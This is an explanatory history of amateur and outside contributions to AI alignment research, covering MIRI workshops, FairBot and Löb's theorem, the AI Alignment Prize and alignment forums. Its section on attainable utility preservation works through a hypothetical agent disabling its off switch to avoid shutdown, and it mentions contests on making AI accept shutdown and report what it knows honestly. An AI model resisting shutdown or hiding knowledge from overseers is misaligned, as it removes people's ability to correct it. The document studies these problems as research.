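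The problem was how an AI that rewrites itself could trust the reasoning of its new version. Christiano had brought an idea, and Yudkowsky recalled in a MIRI newsletter that the group spent the week proving that "version after version" of it couldn't work, until one seemed to. The idea concerned the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. The four found a way around this limit for systems that assign probabilities to sentences, provided the system can be very slightly imprecise about its own probabilities. They proved that such a system exists but didn't show how to build one.

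This success persuaded MIRI to spend much of 2013 on workshops. MIRI (2013) said that research on AI strategy was hard to buy, because very few people knew enough to contribute, and that academics would take up mathematics more readily. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the workshops were also meant to find people to hire and to introduce more researchers to MIRI's research problems. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the participants and subjects of each workshop.

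| Workshop | People | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley | 4 | How self-modifying systems can trust themselves |
| April 2013, Berkeley | 12 | Several open problems at once, over three weeks |
| July 2013, Berkeley | 8 | Self-trust; probabilities for mathematical statements |
| September 2013, Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| November 2013, Oxford | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves; probabilities for mathematical statements |
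| December 2013, Berkeley | 13 | Self-trust; combining logic and probability |
| May 2014, Berkeley | 9 | Various problems, with past participants only |

Apart from Yudkowsky, 34 people attended at least one of these seven workshops. When they first came, 26 of them were at a university or research institute, five were at Google, and three were independent. Two of the independents, Wei Dai and Gary Drescher, attended in September 2013, as did Vladimir Slepnev, who was by then at Google. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory because he thought it helped people build unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. He told a LessWrong reader that he was going anyway because he was curious what direction the others would take.

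Most of these people therefore had an income or a university place, but not for alignment work. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the best-known paper from the workshops, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) thanked MIRI for its "hospitality and support" during the three weeks in April. One of the six, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, also had partial support from the US National Science Foundation while working on the paper. For a later summer programme, MIRI offered food, lodging and sometimes help with travel, according to the *MSFP 2019 participant application*.

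MIRI chose most of the questions. In April 2013 it tried as many problems with as many people as it could, to find out which were tractable and who was likely to contribute again. That October, in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. Muehlhauser was contacting technical people who might want to attend workshops. From 2015, MIRI ran introductory workshops that each covered one topic from its technical agenda, such as logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one can't yet prove or refute.

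Workshop participants were persistently slow to write up their results. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* explained that earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so participants in the December 2013 workshop set aside time during and just after it to write seven short, rough reports. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists one by Nate Soares, who was still an engineer at Google. MIRI still describes results from three earlier 2013 workshops as "being written up" on a web page with entries up to July 2018.

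### Programs that read each other's code

The cooperation paper began with a LessWrong puzzle about the prisoner's dilemma. With the usual numbers, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other player does, so two players who defect for this reason get 1 each instead of 2.

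In one version of the game, the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. Game theorists had known one way for them to cooperate since the 1980s. A program can check whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, cooperate if it is, and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program, now called CliqueBot, get 2 points each. Nobody gains by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it. But Andrew Critch noted in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that this is fragile, since even adding a comment to one copy's code would make it defect against the other.

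A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what the opponent will do. But if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision.

Slepnev's idea was to have programs search for proofs. In his 2010 post *AI cooperation in practice*, he described a program that checks every proof up to some enormous length, looking for one that shows the program itself returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. He then described a harder case with two programs, each searching for a proof that both will return the same value. He thought that the single program would return 1 and that the pair would cooperate, but he had been studying the relevant logic for only four days and wasn't sure his proof was right.

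Vladimir Nesov asked Slepnev to put the proof on the LessWrong wiki, and several readers worked through it. Dai got stuck on the step where a program refers to itself and asked how to turn the logicians' formula into code, which another reader explained. Others confused what is true with what a program can prove. One commenter complained that readers were voting up mistaken criticisms, even after someone had refuted them, while the correct replies got few votes. Slepnev agreed, but had kept quiet because he might be biased. Readers checked his proof carefully for free, but he had to spend much of the discussion explaining elementary logic.

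### Why two FairBots cooperate

The answer to Slepnev's puzzles comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Such a system can make statements about computer programs and about its own proofs by encoding them as numbers. If □P means "the system can prove P", Löb's theorem is:

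If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if the system can prove P, then P is true. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system can prove this only when it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because people normally assume that whatever they can prove is true.

A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves □P → P, and add "P is false" as an extra axiom. The enlarged system then proves that the original system doesn't prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because a contradiction in the enlarged system would give the original system a proof of P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent, so the original system proves P.

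In Slepnev's simpler puzzle, P is the statement "this program returns 1". The system can prove from the program's code that the program will return 1 if there is a proof that it does. This statement is □P → P, so by Löb's theorem the system proves P. The program finds the proof and returns 1.

FairBot is a cleaner version of the programs in Slepnev's harder puzzle. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Suppose two people write FairBots separately. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues reproduce Slepnev's proof that both cooperate:

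1. From the two programs' code, □B → A and □A → B.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate.

A FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects if its search fails. This rule makes the two outcomes asymmetric, although many people would expect two FairBots to be as likely to defect as to cooperate, since each one's choice depends on evidence about the other. To prove that both will defect, the system would have to prove that neither search succeeds. It can't do this, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that the other program cooperates, and the system can't rule out its own inconsistency.

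As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot is also a large improvement on CliqueBot because two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different formal systems. The proof also works for programs with limited time, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length, if the limit is high enough.

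The searches are still far too long to run. Slepnev guessed that the programs would need a proof about 10,000 symbols long, which meant trying about 2<sup>10,000</sup> candidates. A commenter estimated that a home computer could search all proofs up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500.

### From the forum to a paper

Slepnev tried to write an academic paper on his own. In May 2012 he posted the first two parts of a draft in *loebian cooperation version 2* and admitted that he had "no clue about academic writing". A reader called Twan pointed out that one step assumed an efficient way of writing proofs and another needed a few more symbols than Slepnev had allowed. Slepnev accepted both points. Another reader found the draft very clear but advised him to define terms such as "computer program" before using them. Slepnev planned four or five more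 parts, but the paper was still an unpublished draft when Barasz and colleagues cited it in 2014.

Later in 2012 he learned by accident that academics had been studying part of the problem for years. In *AI cooperation is already studied in academia as “program equilibrium”*, he listed papers from 2004, 2009 and 2012 on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. He and LaVictoire had both searched for earlier work but missed these papers, in his case because he hadn't used the right keywords. He called the experience a "mini-crisis of faith" that had given him a new appreciation of academia. As far as he could tell, his main result, the method based on Löb's theorem, was still new. A commenter remarked that knowing the right keywords is one of the benefits of belonging to a research group.

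*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a paper with six authors, came out of the April 2013 workshop. LaVictoire announced it on LessWrong that June, about six weeks after the workshop ended, and traced it back to Slepnev's 2010 post. Besides tidying up an old proof, the paper defined a class of "modal agents", programs that decide only by what they can prove about how an opponent acts toward them and toward certain simpler programs. Barasz and Herreshoff then wrote software to work out what any two reasonably simple modal agents would do against each other.

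With this software, the group found PrudentBot, which fixes FairBot's main weakness. FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could safely have 3. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. For the second proof, PrudentBot also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because otherwise it couldn't prove that another PrudentBot would defect against DefectBot.

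The table shows the points each program on the left gets against the opponents along the top.

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Exact copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs the test involving DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot. Such an agent can prove that both opponents will cooperate with it, so it cannot tell them apart.

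Barasz and colleagues used a joke to answer the objection that exploiting a program that always cooperates is unfair. If a cold virus "chose" not to mutate into something worse, nobody would repay it by infecting their friends. LaVictoire similarly didn't want an agent to make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it. These examples work because viruses and rocks have no interests that matter. They wouldn't justify exploiting a person who trusted everyone, but LaVictoire noted that someone who cares about the other player may not be in a true prisoner's dilemma.

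Readers of the announcement raised a more practical problem, which is that a program that defects whenever it can't find a proof will end up defecting against anything much more intelligent than itself. Someone replied that this isn't inevitable, because a complicated program can still make its response to a particular opponent easy to prove. That is right, but the more intelligent program then has to make itself understood.

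The group couldn't find a sensible definition of the best modal agent. For any two that behave differently, some third agent cooperates with one and defects against the other, so no agent does best against everyone. The group also said they hadn't shown that intelligent agents will cooperate in real life, since real agents can't perfectly exchange source code and the computations might take far too long. In their view, the theorems showed only that a better approach to decision theory was possible.

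The work had more academic follow-up than most forum ideas. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites a version presented at a workshop of the AAAI's 2014 conference, as well as Critch's extension to programs with limited resources, published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses FairBot and Löb's theorem to show how two programs can cooperate. MIRI itself had moved to probabilistic methods by the time of *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, which acknowledges that the change lost the cooperation Löb's theorem had made possible.

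Most people who write programs for such games use much simpler tricks. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, recalled a tournament where many entries just searched the opponent's code for text that meant "I will cooperate with you". He doubted this quite made sense, but thought it could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computation.

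### Local workshops

Some people wanted to hold their own workshops. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematics student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several others called theirs something like "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI asked them to change the name because it implied that MIRI was running the events. MIRI suggested "MIRIx" instead, by analogy with the independently organised TEDx talks.

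MIRI opened the programme to mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers anywhere in the world (MIRI 2014). A workshop could be several days of work on a particular problem, or a few friends reading MIRI's papers, writing on whiteboards and going out to dinner. MIRI reimbursed organisers' expenses but didn't pay anyone for their time. It sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting or had one join by Skype.

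The groups could be much more open than MIRI's own workshops. *MIRIxAtlanta* (2014) invited anyone interested in "math, programming, or AI" to meet in Decatur, Georgia, at 6 p.m. on a Saturday. The plan was to look at recent work on making decisions under uncertainty, discuss open problems and consider possible research. Someone with a full-time job could attend this much more easily than a three-week program in Berkeley.

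MIRI lists the programme as discontinued as of 2024. Before ending it, MIRI listed 15 groups, from Canberra and Kagoshima to Prague and Vancouver. Kosoy and Joshua Fox were contacts for the one in Tel Aviv. MIRI said it funded the groups to get more people thinking about AI safety, to find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and to find people to hire. Garrabrant, for example, attended a MIRI workshop in May 2015 while still at university and was on its staff by August 2016. "Logical Induction" (2016), of which he was the main author, describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

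### A way into a job, for those who could afford it

Nate Soares is the best-documented case of an associate who became an employee. He was a software engineer at Google in Seattle when he attended the December 2013 workshop, and soon afterwards he told LessWrong readers that MIRI had invited him to become a research associate. One reader assumed he was giving up his salary and asked whether he would do more good by staying at Google and donating. Soares replied that he would do the research in addition to his job and was already giving MIRI a fair part of his pay. He needed money to live, and thought that if MIRI could afford more full-time researchers, he "should certainly not be at the top of the list".

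About a year later, he reported that he was a full-time research fellow at MIRI. In that year he had written twelve papers, nine as the main author, and attended five conferences. He had also compiled MIRI's technical agenda and its guide for new researchers. Outside reviewers considered the quality of the papers in 2016. He became MIRI's executive director in 2015 and later its president.

Others took similar routes. Fallenstein became an associate in 2012 and joined the staff in 2014. Of the eleven outsiders at the April 2013 workshop, four later worked for MIRI: Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Critch and Jessica Taylor. Barasz later signed up to join as well. This is a high proportion for a single event, which suggests that the workshops worked as MIRI intended. MIRI could see how people handled its problems before offering them a job, and participants could find out whether they enjoyed the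 work.

The participants, or whoever was paying them, supplied most of the time and money for this trial. Soares could manage it because Google paid him well and he was willing to spend his free time on mathematics. A graduate student might count three weeks in Berkeley as research, but someone with an ordinary job could use up a year's holiday on them. People looking after children or relatives would have found the evenings and travel difficult. A title and a conference ticket wouldn't have supported someone without savings or a salary, however good they were at logic.

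## Prizes for alignment research

Anyone could enter a prize contest with a finished piece of work written at home, whereas MIRI workshops required an invitation and often several free weeks. In November 2017 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who had devised the proof-searching programs on LessWrong, launched the AI Alignment Prize with money from Paul Christiano. They made 17 awards over four rounds. Few went to complete outsiders, and by the last round the number of entries had fallen by three quarters.

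### How the contest worked

An entry had to contain new ideas about alignment and first appear online during the round. It could be any length, and technical, philosophical and strategic work all qualified. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* ruled out research on the dangers of existing machine learning systems, unless it was relevant to future systems smarter than people. Entrants posted a link in the comments or sent an email. The organisers warned that the judging would be subjective, and Christiano made the final decision.

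The organisers also offered feedback on early entries so that entrants could improve them before the deadline. One organiser repeatedly sent much the same email and eventually published it. He compared alignment research to building a bridge from a bank of well-understood materials, such as mathematics and computer science, to a bank of things like desire and empathy, which nobody yet knows how to build with. He also warned against training a neural network to imitate human values, because an imitation can pass many tests without working for the right reasons. This was useful advice for anyone whose design amounted to making the AI empathetic, though it must have put some entrants off studying how machines could learn values from people.

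| Round | Entry period | Entries | Awards | Paid out | Per entry | Per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov–31 Dec 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | about $375 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 15 Jan–1 Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 15 Apr–30 June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 | $5,000 |
| 4 | 15 July–31 Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |

*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, LessWrong's page on the contest, gives the total as $50,000, but the four sums it lists add up to $60,000, as do the individual awards.

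Part of the fall in entries may be due to how the organisers counted. For the first two rounds they reported the number of entries, and some people sent in several pieces. One second-round entrant listed a philosophy paper and three blog posts. For the third round they reported 12 participants, and in the fourth they allowed only one entry per person.

### Who won

In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called the first round a success and tripled the planned $5,000 in prizes. The first prize of $5,000 went to Scott Garrabrant, by then on MIRI's staff, for classifying the ways that pursuing a proxy for a goal can go wrong. Five people won $2,000 each: Vanessa Kosoy, Tobias Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld of the Foundational Research Institute, and two people with no affiliation, John Maxwell and Alex Mennen. The organisers said they weren't fans of Maxwell's overall proposal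 but found its philosophical ideas intriguing.

Professionals did even better in the second round. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University for a long paper on sources of misalignment. Everitt was also at DeepMind. Garrabrant and Kosoy won again, and so did Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. The only unaffiliated winner, Alex Zhu, received the smallest award, $1,000.

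In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave Kosoy $7,500 for an essay setting out her research agenda and Alexander Turner, a graduate student, $2,500. Turner won $7,500 in the fourth round, and Garrabrant and Abram Demski shared another $7,500. Wei Dai and Ryan Carey, who had already published an academic paper on correcting AI systems, won $2,500 each.

The three winners whom the organisers listed as unaffiliated received a total of $5,000, a twelfth of the prize money. Counting Dai as a hobbyist raises the share to an eighth. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner had a part in eight of the 17 awards. The listed affiliations don't reliably show who had a salary. The organisers listed Kosoy under MIRI, for example, where she was a research associate rather than an employee.

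### Turner's penalty for side effects

Turner came closest to the kind of newcomer the organisers might have hoped for. He was taking courses and researching the computational design of molecules while working on his third-round entry. Half of the entry was about "whitelisting", which limits an AI to an approved list of changes to its surroundings. He spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on the idea for a few months, on his daily walks, in the shower and in dull classes. The other half answered Demski's criticism of whitelisting, a problem he solved in about five hours, much of it on a flight home.

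His winning fourth-round entry, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, was about attainable utility preservation (AUP), a more general way of discouraging side effects that he had first proposed in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He wrote so much for that earlier post that he hurt his wrists. In the winning entry, he thanked his mother for letting him dictate an entire paper to her, including the formatting code, and John Maxwell for helping him to keep working.

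*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robot in a factory. If its designers leave expensive equipment out of its reward, the robot may break the equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards won't repair it. Listing everything the robot mustn't damage is impractical. Turner proposed giving the robot extra goals, which can be random, and penalising any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Most goals depend on some of the same things, such as being able to move about, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue random goals will probably also protect its ability to pursue the right one.

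For each auxiliary goal i, let Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) − Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward R minus a scaled version of the penalty:

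R<sub>AUP</sub>(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is the sum of the Q<sub>i</sub>(s, ∅), so the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The designer chooses λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose an agent will shut down for good unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, at one point per step. If each step's delay reduces a reward by 0.4%, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. The agent can get all 250 by disabling the switch now, but doing nothing is worth almost as much because it can still disable the switch at the next step. Turner and colleagues put the value of doing nothing at 249, so the penalty for the difference is only 1. By their definitions the value should arguably be 250, since the agent never goes off, but the penalty is negligible either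 way.

Their solution is to have the agent look further ahead, using a model of the world to compare disabling the switch with doing nothing for several steps. After those steps, the agent is either on, with 250 points to come, or off, with none, so the penalty is 250. Dividing by SCALE and multiplying by 0.67, the λ in most of the experiments, reduces the penalty to about 0.67. Reaching the main goal gives a reward of 1, but it also ends the episode and with it every auxiliary goal, which adds another penalty of 0.67. Disabling the switch and finishing the task therefore gives a total of 1 − 0.67 − 0.67 = −0.34, so the agent does better by letting the shutdown happen.

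This works only because the penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Avoiding shutdown is such a gain, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it.

The choice of comparison matters too. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If it is penalized for any difference from what would have happened had it never acted, the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

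They tested the method on five small grids, where an agent had to avoid pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting back the rescued vase, or interfering with a moving pallet. An ordinary reinforcement learner failed the first three tests. The full method passed all five with 30 random auxiliary goals. In further trials, five goals were enough to make a simpler version, which learned without a model of the world, behave cautiously. That version failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead.

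These results are encouraging but modest. The successful agent had a perfect model of a tiny world, and a factory robot won't have a perfect model of its surroundings. The researchers also expected that a rival method, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, would pass all five tests if it used the same comparison and counted gains. The experiments are therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for random goals. Setting λ is also awkward, because the agent never finishes its task when λ is above 1.

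*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) later criticized the method because the options it protects are the agent's own. Harm to a person counts only if it changes what the agent could do later, so the method would need something extra to protect people for their own sake.

The work became part of academic research. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites the version in the proceedings of a 2020 conference on AI and ethics, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the step-by-step comparison with doing nothing. Turner included the paper in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). His career wasn't due to the prize alone. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2019) announced the fourth-round award as a win for a former intern, and Turner had originally developed whitelisting partly for his application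 there.

### Did the money produce new work?

The prize led some people to start working on alignment. One LessWrong reader wrote after the first round that it had spurred them to put real effort into alignment, though they were sure the money wasn't the reason. The prize suggested to them that serious researchers wanted to hear from "random amateur LW readers like me". It also helped that they had once argued on the site with one of the winners, whom they considered an equal. Another reader might have tried to submit something if they had realised that blog posts could count as entries.

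The clearest effects were on people already in the field. Garrabrant's winning post had been in his drafts for months, about a fifth finished, and he said that completing it for the prize had started him writing publicly. Kosoy thought that without the prize she would probably have written her essay much later or not at all, because she was reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. The essay set out a research agenda, and the non-profit ALTER later offered $50,000, and possibly a job, for the best contribution to it submitted before October 2023, according to *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER*.

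One reader objected to Everitt and Hutter's award because their 67-page paper was already in progress when the round opened. The reader couldn't see the point of rewarding it if the aim was to produce work that wouldn't otherwise exist. The reply seems to be Christiano's, since the writer described the prize money as his own. He wanted people who did good alignment research to have plenty of money, whether or not a prize had motivated them. He also thought a rule against paying for work already under way would push every winner to pretend that the work had depended on the prize. He was probably right about the incentives, but his policy meant that amateurs had to compete against people with salaries.

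### Why the entries dried up

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the contest in January 2019 because participation had slowed from round to round (*Announcement*). Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one later couldn't find the write-up. The comments under the final results are therefore the best record of what went wrong.

Slepnev thought novelty had attracted many of the first entrants. In his view, nobody would do good safety research just for a chance at $5,000, and ten times the money would mostly bring in bad entries. He thought more prestige would have helped, but he didn't know where to get it, and he expected each drop in entries to reduce the prestige further. He admitted that he had suggested ending the prize mainly because he didn't enjoy running something that wasn't growing, however important the cause.

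One commenter objected that a fall in entries should correct itself, because each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. The figures give this some support. In the fourth round two entries in five won something, compared with about one in seven in the first two rounds, and the number of entries fell only slightly after the third. But the fourth round was also more than twice as long as the third, because the organisers hoped extra time would bring in more work.

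Turner's less flattering guess was that about 30 people had tried alignment research for the first time, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. He had felt discouraged himself in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been his only motivation. Someone else said that after the first round the prize had come to feel like an award for the best recent work by people who would have done it anyway, and that they had stopped thinking about it.

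Time was a related problem. A member of the LessWrong team thought a winning entry would have taken him about a month, which his job didn't allow. As far as he could tell, every winner either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. Turner, who worked on whitelisting in his spare time, was a counterexample, though he was a student, and students have more flexible schedules than most people with jobs.

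Before the second deadline, the organisers admitted they hadn't made it clear enough that the contest was continuing with more prize money. Meanwhile, Christiano was offering a separate $10,000 for the best evidence that his own approach to alignment was doomed, and at least one doctoral student entered that contest instead.

One reader wanted two prizes, a prestigious one for the best work and another, paid whenever an entry was good enough, for people without funding. Another thought prizes needed to run for more than a year before promising researchers would plan around them. A third thought AI safety camps, where beginners work on research together, had been significantly more effective. Turner's account seems to have persuaded Slepnev that a competition was the wrong format for beginners, who "need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes". He now favoured subsidies for studying and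 mentoring. A reader warned that experienced researchers had little time for mentoring and that money was unlikely to change this.

### Bigger purses

Later contests offered more money and attracted more entries, so Slepnev was too pessimistic about money's effect on participation. The table leaves out honourable mentions.

| Contest | Submissions | Prizes | Total | Per submission | Per prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
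| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | about 99 | 17 | $60,000 | $606 | $3,529 |
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | 197 | 32 | $250,000 | $1,269 | $7,813 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | 7 | $61,000 | $517 | $8,714 |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,667 | $37,500 |

Christiano's new organisation, the Alignment Research Center, ran the 2022 contest. Entrants had to propose ways to make an AI model give honest answers based on information that it has but its overseers can't check. The Center awarded $274,000 in total, including 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest was mostly a way for the Center, then just Christiano and one colleague, to find people to hire. It could therefore succeed as recruitment even if nobody solved the problem. A LessWrong reader later wasn't aware of any proposals that had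 looked especially promising and new.

The results give little information about how many winners were amateurs. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* names most of the first eight recipients but doesn't list their jobs, and one recipient asked to remain anonymous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on the Center's board. He had almost no formal technical education, but he had discussed AI safety at length with Christiano, an advantage most newcomers didn't have.

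The AI Alignment Awards focused on how to make an AI accept being shut down and how to stop a trained system from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations. The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for two theorems on why shutdown is difficult and a proposed way around them. Another went to a team that had entered a paper on using language models to write tests for language models. One participant, who didn't mention winning anything, said the contest had been worthwhile because it had forced them to read more about alignment.

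For the Worldviews Contest, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Outsiders could attempt this more easily than a new algorithm. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. He also announced $75,000 for the Forecasting Research Institute, 50% more than any entrant received, for a forecasting tournament outside the contest.

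The least conventional winners came from a smaller competition, run in 2018 by the AI company GoodAI, on how to avoid a dangerous race to build advanced AI. One award went to Morris Stuttard, a screenwriter with a degree in archaeology, and Anastasia Slabukho, a student of science fiction writing, for proposing a guild of AI engineers. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* doesn't suggest that either had a technical background. Evidently, people from much further outside the field could enter when the question was about institutions instead of mathematics.

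AI contests can still attract many people. ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, drew 1,455 teams and 90 papers in 2025, and its 2026 edition has already given out a $37,500 milestone prize. Entrants write software to solve reasoning puzzles, which isn't alignment research, but the comparison helps explain the difficulties faced by organisers of alignment prizes. A computer can score thousands of puzzle-solving programs on hidden tests without knowing who wrote them. Nobody has an equivalent test for ideas about alignment, so an expert has to read and judge each entry.

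## How the work was checked

Contest judges read only a small part of what unpaid researchers wrote. The rest depended on forum readers choosing to look at it, unless the writer belonged to a private list or submitted the work to a conference or journal. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had MIRI's research examined much more closely, asking eight academics to review it before deciding on a grant.

### Comments, votes and private lists

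Forum readers were good at finding a wrong step or an unstated assumption in a short argument, as they did with Slepnev's draft on programs that cooperate. They were worse at noticing similar earlier work, as Slepnev discovered two years later. Votes were a poor guide to correctness, since they had favoured mistaken criticisms of his proof. A post could also escape criticism because hardly anyone had read it closely, which seems to have happened to Dai's 2003 message on evolution.

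The SL4 mailing list had no referees, so nobody could settle a dispute or insist on an answer. In a 2006 argument there over smiley faces, Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to a "different algorithm", and Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky hadn't demonstrated a general problem. Yudkowsky kept the disputed passage.

Members of the private decision theory list already knew the subject, so they spent less time on misunderstandings. One of them found the puzzle that Dai's theory couldn't handle. But a few people with the same background can easily overlook the same thing, and outsiders couldn't see the messages to correct them.

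### The Agent Foundations Forum

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which opened in November 2014, was meant to keep the expertise of a private list while letting everyone read the discussion. Slepnev got the project started, and MIRI helped build it. According to Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), many of its early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written about the subject on LessWrong. MIRI also wanted a site it could show to academics, because those it had sent to LessWrong had wondered why people there were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter alongside decision theory.

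At first only invited members could write on the forum. When MIRI (2015) launched it publicly that March, outsiders could log in with a Facebook account and post a link to their own writing elsewhere. Only members could see the link until two of them liked it, after which it became visible to everyone. Other members could reply after the first like. Someone who linked to good original work could then receive an invitation to join. The organisers took advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, which also gives users more privileges as they prove themselves.

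This was a reasonable way to keep out spam and confused posts. It was less suited to catching mistakes in the members' shared assumptions, because an outsider's criticism needed approval from two people who probably held those assumptions. The rules on subject matter had a similar effect. Decision theory and the rest of MIRI's agenda were on topic, but general advances in machine learning were not, unless the writer applied them directly to that agenda. Anyone who thought machine learning had made the agenda less relevant would have had to argue that elsewhere.

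Even members couldn't count on a response. An early user warned that mathematical proposals take longer to write and digest than ordinary posts, and advised people not to be discouraged if nobody seemed to be reading. When nobody replied to a proof, its author couldn't tell whether it was correct, wrong or unread.

### The Alignment Forum

By 2018 the older forum had become hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team gave these reasons for replacing it, and added that the field had grown beyond the one approach the forum was named after. He thought researchers still needed somewhere "semi-private" to talk.

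Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of the Forum's main goals was to make it easier for new people to start doing technical research. Yet only 50 to 100 people could post directly, most of them at research organisations, and the team expected that number to grow slowly. To let others take part, the team copied everything on the Forum to LessWrong, where anyone could comment. Members could promote a post or comment from LessWrong to the Forum, and its author could then reply to members on the Forum.

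An outsider whose post was rejected was therefore much better off than under the 2015 system, which kept a link hidden from the public unless it got two likes. The rejected post stayed on LessWrong, where people could read and argue with it.

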